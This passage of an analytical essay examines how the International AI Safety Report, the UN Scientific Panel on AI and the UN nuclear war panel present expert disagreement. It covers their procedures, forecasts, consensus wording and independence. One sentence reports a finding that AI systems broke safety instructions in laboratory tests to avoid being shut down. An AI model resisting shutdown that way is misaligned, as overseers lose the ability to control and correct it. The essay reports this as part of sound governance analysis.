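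A fall in support does not always mean that a report communicated badly. A reader who learns that four in ten experts doubt a danger has reason to be less sure of it, and a report that kept this reader's support by omitting the doubters would have been misleading. Reporting disagreement does harm when readers overestimate it, for example by treating three dissenters in a hundred as an even split, or when they conclude that nothing is worth doing until the experts agree. Measuring support alone cannot distinguish these errors from a reasonable change of mind.

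### Officials and AI

None of these experiments tested ministers, diplomats or the officials who brief them. These readers might handle reported disagreement better than the public, since they have advisers who can explain a range and many are used to conflicting advice. But they might also handle it worse, because they have policies to defend and a divided panel lets them choose the expert who suits them. Surveys such as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) record what officials think about AI, but do not show how they would treat a report in which experts disagree about it.

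Recent research on AI has mostly not examined how readers respond to reported disagreement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI's dangers on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree, but did not test how other people respond to that disagreement.

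No experiment seems to have compared how readers respond to AI experts' competing forecasts when they are shown as an average, a range and a position map. A survey of about 570 people by the research group AI Impacts tested a related question, how arguments about AI risk change people's estimates of existential risk. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, participants who read arguments for AI risk together with counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise them. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so small shifts mean little. The survey did not examine the effect of how many experts supported an argument or of their standing.

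### What carries over to unfamiliar catastrophes

The findings about words and numbers probably apply to any subject, because they recur across languages and topics. On this evidence, "the risk is low but uncertain" is among the worst ways a panel could report a risk, because it combines a likelihood word that readers interpret differently with the kind of verbal admission of uncertainty that lowered trust most. "Most estimates lie between 1 and 3 per cent, with a median of 2" would lower trust only slightly, if the experts' estimates do form one cluster.

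The findings about consensus apply less well to a panel on AI or engineered pandemics. Climate researchers could test a message about 97 per cent agreement because that agreement exists, but the panel could not report similar agreement about the size of the risk. Its readers would also have fewer settled opinions. The climate message changed perceptions most among people who had not heard it before, so a first report on an unfamiliar danger might influence readers more than any climate report now could, whether it stressed agreement or dissent.

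Comparisons between studies are also rough. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found 68 different measures of uncertainty, so an effect of 0.1 in one experiment may not mean the same as 0.1 in another.

A panel could fill some of these gaps by testing its own drafts. It might show one group of delegates a range and another a position map of the same dispute, then ask both groups what the experts disagree about and whether they trust the authors. With 195 delegates split into two groups, the test would probably detect an effect of 0.4 or more, such as the harm done by verbal statements of uncertainty. An effect of 0.15, like that of a numerical range, would take about 700 people per group to detect, so the panel would also have to include the officials who advise the delegates.

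## How the new AI and nuclear war assessments handle disagreement

Three international assessments have already had to handle disagreement about catastrophic risks. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England called for the International AI Safety Report, which covers the most capable AI systems. The UN has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which also studies AI's benefits, and a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war.

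In September 2024, before the UN's AI panel existed, a UN advisory body recommended a group of AI experts modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). When governments created the AI panel, they kept the IPCC's task of reviewing existing research but did not give themselves the power to approve the new panel's summary line by line.

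| | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | UN panel on nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts? | The Chair decides who writes; 29 countries and three organisations nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list of 40 | The Secretary-General appoints 21 |
| Who controls the text? | The Chair and the writers | The 40 members | The 21 members |
| Who must agree? | Nobody outside the writing team | The members, in "broad consensus" | The members have to draw "key conclusions" |
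| How does disagreement appear? | Mainly as scenarios and forecasts | In a few passages, without names | The report is due in 2027 |

### The International AI Safety Report

An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. Its original rules, the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, give the Chair the final decision on who writes the report. Their section on "dispute management" commits the Chair and the secretariat to working towards consensus.

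According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the latest edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to the nominated advisers, as well as to a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers used the comments "where appropriate". The nominated advisers gave only technical feedback, so no government could block a sentence through its nominee.

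The AI Safety Report's disclaimer goes further than most, stating that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. An IPCC summary at least shows that no government insisted on blocking the text. Readers cannot infer even that much from the AI Safety Report's list of more than 100 contributors, and should judge the text by the evidence it cites. This arrangement protects awkward findings from officials, but an adviser whose objection the writers reject does not get a footnote, as Austria and Tuvalu did from the IPCC.

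Governments can set out their own views in the forewords. The British minister wrote mainly about trust, adoption and prosperity. The Indian minister linked safety to inclusion and called for fair access to data and computing power. Their priorities differed, but because each minister signed a separate foreword, they did not have to negotiate a common text. A panel on catastrophic risks could also offer separate forewords to governments that want to object in general terms, as Australia did in the agricultural assessment.

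Experts differ sharply about how fast AI will improve. The executive summary gives three possibilities up to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues call all three plausible and draw on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The summary does not give probabilities for the three possibilities or identify which experts expect each one.

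Bengio was more specific at a press briefing in July 2026, for which the United Nations published an automatic transcript. His answer contained most of what a position map needs. He said some researchers think AI has reached a plateau. He saw no evidence for this, although companies could still "hit a wall" the following month. Others expect the exponential trend to continue, and some people in AI companies think self-accelerating progress could be 18 months to two years away. He said that if AI reaches a plateau, other countries can soon catch up with the leaders, whereas continued exponential growth would probably widen the gap in economic and military power.

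Scenarios let people with different expectations agree on a text, because nobody has to accept that any particular scenario will happen. They are less useful for deciding how much to spend. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 billion dollars and would prevent a loss of 100 billion, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the probability of acceleration is above 10 per cent. A minister who knows only that acceleration is "plausible" cannot tell whether to buy it. If the experts' estimates ran from 2 to 40 per cent, the minister would at least know that the decision depends on which of them is right.

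The summary treats the disagreement about when to act more evenly, giving the reasons on both sides. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. How to weigh one mistake against the other is partly a question of values, so a scientific report can properly leave it open.

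### A mandate without rules for disagreement

The UN General Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. They must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and does not cover military uses of AI.

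The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". The resolution contains no such instruction. It asks for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research, and does not specify what members should do when they disagree. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague text. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported that a June 2025 draft already had less detail than earlier ones.

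A more detailed model was available to governments from April 2025, when Morse, Trager and Lall published *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They suggested that a committee of independent experts should write the annual report and adopt a norm of including "all credible positions". A council of 40 member states would then review the report. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states.

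This reverses the default in Bressler and Alstott's plan. With 40 delegates voting under their 90 per cent rule, five could delete a line by refusing to approve it. Under Morse and colleagues' plan, a line would stay unless 27 states voted to change it. That plan is weaker at the final vote, which also requires two-thirds, so 14 states could threaten to reject the whole report unless the experts removed a passage. The General Assembly avoided that danger by leaving out the council of states, but it also left out the dissenting footnotes and the norm about credible positions.

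The Inquirer reported that the Secretary-General chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The General Assembly appointed them, including two Americans, in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

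At the same meeting, the British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The preliminary report records one meeting in person and more than 60 online, but gives no procedure for settling a dispute.

### Where the preliminary report mentions disagreement

The report, published on 1 July 2026, identifies disagreement among experts in only three places in about 40 pages of main text. Two concern the economy. The third concerns elections, where the report describes automated calls to voters that used cloned voices and a presidential election that Romania's constitutional court annulled. It says that some experts associate such cases with interference using AI and that others contest this. It does not identify the experts or give their reasons, so a reader cannot tell whether they disagree about who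 made the material, whether AI was involved or whether it changed any votes.

The passage on economic forecasts is much more informative. It presents a spread of estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more:

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Under 1% over ten years | AI's contribution to total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital |
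| 5–7% over ten years | Increase in gross domestic product |
| About tenfold | Increase in output if AI automates nearly all work |
| 1.2% a year by 2030 | Median forecast for US productivity from a large survey of experts |

These figures measure different things, so they do not form a range. Brad Smith of Microsoft has argued that disagreements about AI often arise because people do not share a definition of the problem, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*, and this list supports his argument. The last figure is also ambiguous. The main text describes the 1.2 per cent as AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth, which would include growth from all other causes. If the main text is right, AI alone would raise productivity by about 6 per cent in five years, at least six times the increase that the lowest estimate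 allows in ten years.

The same footnote contains the report's most useful statement about a disagreement. In the survey, most of the difference between experts was within scenarios, not between them. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less because they expected different rates of AI progress. The calculation behind such a finding splits the variance of the forecasts into two parts:

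total variance = variance within scenarios + variance between scenarios.

Suppose slow and rapid AI progress are equally likely, and the average forecast of productivity growth is 1 per cent for slow progress and 2 per cent for rapid progress. The variance between scenarios is then 0.5² = 0.25. If individual forecasts within each scenario have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the variance within scenarios is 1. Learning how fast AI will progress would remove only a fifth of the total variance (0.25 of 1.25).

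Bengio gave nearly the opposite explanation at the press briefing. He said economists typically reach different conclusions because they have a "different mental picture of where AI will go". He may have had longer forecasts in mind, since a tenfold rise in output depends on what AI can do. But for 2030, the survey is a reason to study employers and workers, while Bengio's explanation is a reason to study AI capabilities. A government deciding what to fund needs to know which is right, but the report leaves the survey, which is the better evidence, in a footnote.

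The report also resolves one conflict too quickly. It cites a study that found a relative fall in employment of about 15 per cent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be so, but the American result is for young workers in exposed jobs, while the Danish result is for the whole economy. The difference could come from age or method instead. The report later acknowledges that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

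A table on access to AI models comes closest to a map of policy options. It compares models that a company keeps private with several kinds that anyone can download. Outsiders have a great deal of control over an open model and none over a private one, but developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of an open model once they have released it. Supporters and opponents of openness could both accept the table because it shows the drawbacks of each choice.

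The report does not give the largest risk similar treatment. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It gives no probability and does not mention how much experts' estimates differ, although the 2022 forecasting tournament and its sequel had measured this.

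Near the end, the members list subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The list includes two kinds of uncertainty that the biodiversity panel, IPBES, would label differently. Economic forecasts diverge because researchers make different assumptions about AI adoption and new kinds of work, which IPBES might call "unresolved". How far AI would help someone create a pandemic is poorly understood, which is closer to "inconclusive". A panel could ask the competing forecasting teams to run their models on each other's assumptions, whereas someone first has to gather the evidence on pandemic risk.

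### "The floor of our concern"

According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The same phrase appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report in which the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended the panel, though the consensus there was a "majority" one. The disclaimer is therefore mostly standard wording and reveals little about what the panel's 40 members think.

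Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who chairs the panel with Bengio, described the result differently at the briefing. She called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and said the report contains "the minimum we all agree on". When 40 scientists have to agree, she explained, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

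If the disclaimer is accurate, not everyone can have agreed with all of the report. A floor is also different from a centre. Suppose five members put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 30 per cent. All five could accept a floor of "at least 0.1 per cent", but two would consider the centre, 5 per cent, too high. If the report is near the centre, some members probably think it too alarming, and their views are as absent from the text as the views of those who think it too mild.

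Ressa's account matches what Brysse and colleagues suspected, that dramatic claims face a higher standard of proof in group assessments. It also shows that this can happen without governments taking part. Because she was candid about it, officials who watched the briefing learned that some members have greater worries. Officials who read only the report did not learn this, and neither group learned what the worries are.

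Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the panel for presenting a "smoothed" consensus. It argues that 40 experts from many disciplines and regions would be expected to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it can make contested views visible. The members can fairly reply that the report is preliminary. Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half, and many of them had never worked together. But a short deadline is a better excuse for omitting a full map of members' positions than for omitting a sentence such as "members disagreed about how likely this is".

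The report also smooths over disagreements about values. Both chairs insisted at the briefing that the panel does not make recommendations. Bengio argued that people distort the truth when they mix it with preferences, and mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Yet the report states that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems, and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. Many people would support both positions, but both depend on how one weighs free expression, innovation and protection from harm. Bressler and Alstott's plan would at least label such statements as recommendations and put them to a vote.

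### Independence and conflicts of interest

Critics have also questioned how the public can judge the members' independence. Ukraine abstained from the appointment vote over the Russian nominee, who its delegate said had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United States complained that the UN had chosen the panel in a "nontransparent way". Tech Policy Press wants an itemised disclosure of each member's interests, though it says it has found no evidence of capture.

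The rules partly address these concerns. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep this information up to date. As UN experts on mission, members also promise not to accept instructions from any government or other source. The staff who help with drafting take direction from the panel on matters of content.

A promise not to take instructions does not cover an expert who owns shares in an AI company or hopes to work for one. The resolution requires the UN to publish voluntary contributions, and the report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the members' disclosures, and the report's list of members gives each person's country but not their employer. Publishing the disclosures would take little effort and would help readers judge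 any minority views the panel decided to print.

The two AI reports are not fully independent of each other either. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the AI Safety Report. The UN report also cites the AI Safety Report repeatedly, including for its account of the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. The overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, but the UN panel could state which of its findings rest mainly on the earlier report.

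### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

The General Assembly set up the nuclear panel in December 2024. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel must examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later and from local to planetary scale. The United Nations says the last comparable UN study dates from 1988. The new panel must draw key conclusions, identify where more research is needed and report to the General Assembly in 2027.

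UNA-UK reports that Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution and that 144 countries, including China and eight members of NATO, supported it. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, and that France and the United Kingdom reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states thus withheld their support, and under the IPCC's rules any one of them could have held up the summary.

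The Secretary-General appointed the 21 members, and TWAS reports that Ana María Cetto Kramis, a former senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, chairs the panel. Seven working groups are reviewing the research, and the whole panel meets every three months, according to The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes how the panel consulted governments and outside experts in April 2026 at a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

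The dispute over how much soot would reach the stratosphere will be hard to handle, because a request for "key conclusions" does not specify what the members should do if they accept both camps' models as serious work. Dividing the review among working groups could also hide the dispute. Suppose the experts on the atmosphere have one estimate of 0.01 million tonnes of soot and another of 3.2 million, as in the illustrative case described earlier, and pass on the average of 1.6 million to the experts on agriculture. The agricultural experts would then project a moderate fall in harvests that neither camp expects, and readers would see no sign of the disagreement. The agricultural experts should instead calculate harvests for both estimates.

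Tomonaga, the panel's deputy chair and a survivor of the atomic bombings, has already told reporters that the panel hopes to influence nuclear states by demonstrating that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Even the study by Xia and colleagues, which estimated that more than five billion people could starve, did not predict human extinction. A survivor's testimony belongs in a study of what nuclear weapons do to people, and Tomonaga is one of 21 members. But governments that opposed the panel will quote his remark if the panel sides with the high estimates. The best defence would be to publish the low-soot case in full, with the panel's reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

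### Speed and freedom from government approval

The AI panel published its report ten months after the General Assembly created it and less than five months after its members were appointed. IPCC governments have spent longer than that negotiating a timetable. No government could delete the finding that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, or the warning that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. This is a substantial advantage on subjects where a few powerful countries have the most to lose from an unwelcome finding.

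Speed matters in assessing AI because the evidence soon goes out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, according to the forecasting survey described earlier, a model could complete 3.1-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The two figures may come from different tests, but an assessment that took six years would be useless on such a question.

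Haste can also lead to errors. The UN report's executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60 per cent, for the United States, compared with 1940. Outside reviewers might have caught this discrepancy and the confusion about productivity. The members plan to consult external experts more widely from now on, whereas the AI Safety Report had outside reviewers before publication.

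A fast report can also miss a dispute that is just beginning. The UN panel describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that had survived decades of human review, relying largely on accounts by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which used the model to secure its Firefox browser. In June, after the panel's data cutoff, the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The short thematic briefs that the panel can issue between its annual reports would be a good place for such corrections.

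Disagreement has not so far become much more visible without a government veto. Experts still negotiated towards the centre. The IPCC is cautious, but it has written rules for recording differing views, and neither AI report describes an equivalent. A government can also ignore a report published against its wishes. In the vote on the AI panel's members, 98 per cent of the votes for or against were in favour, but the United States, which has most of the computing power, voted against. It is also missing from the list of countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report.

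Governments also kept their influence over which questions the panels may ask. The AI panel cannot study military AI, and the nuclear panel's mandate covers the effects of a nuclear war but not its causes. The danger that AI could make a nuclear war more likely therefore falls largely outside both mandates. The AI panel's next annual report is due in May 2027 and the nuclear panel's report is due by that autumn, but neither will have an obvious place for expert disagreement about that danger.
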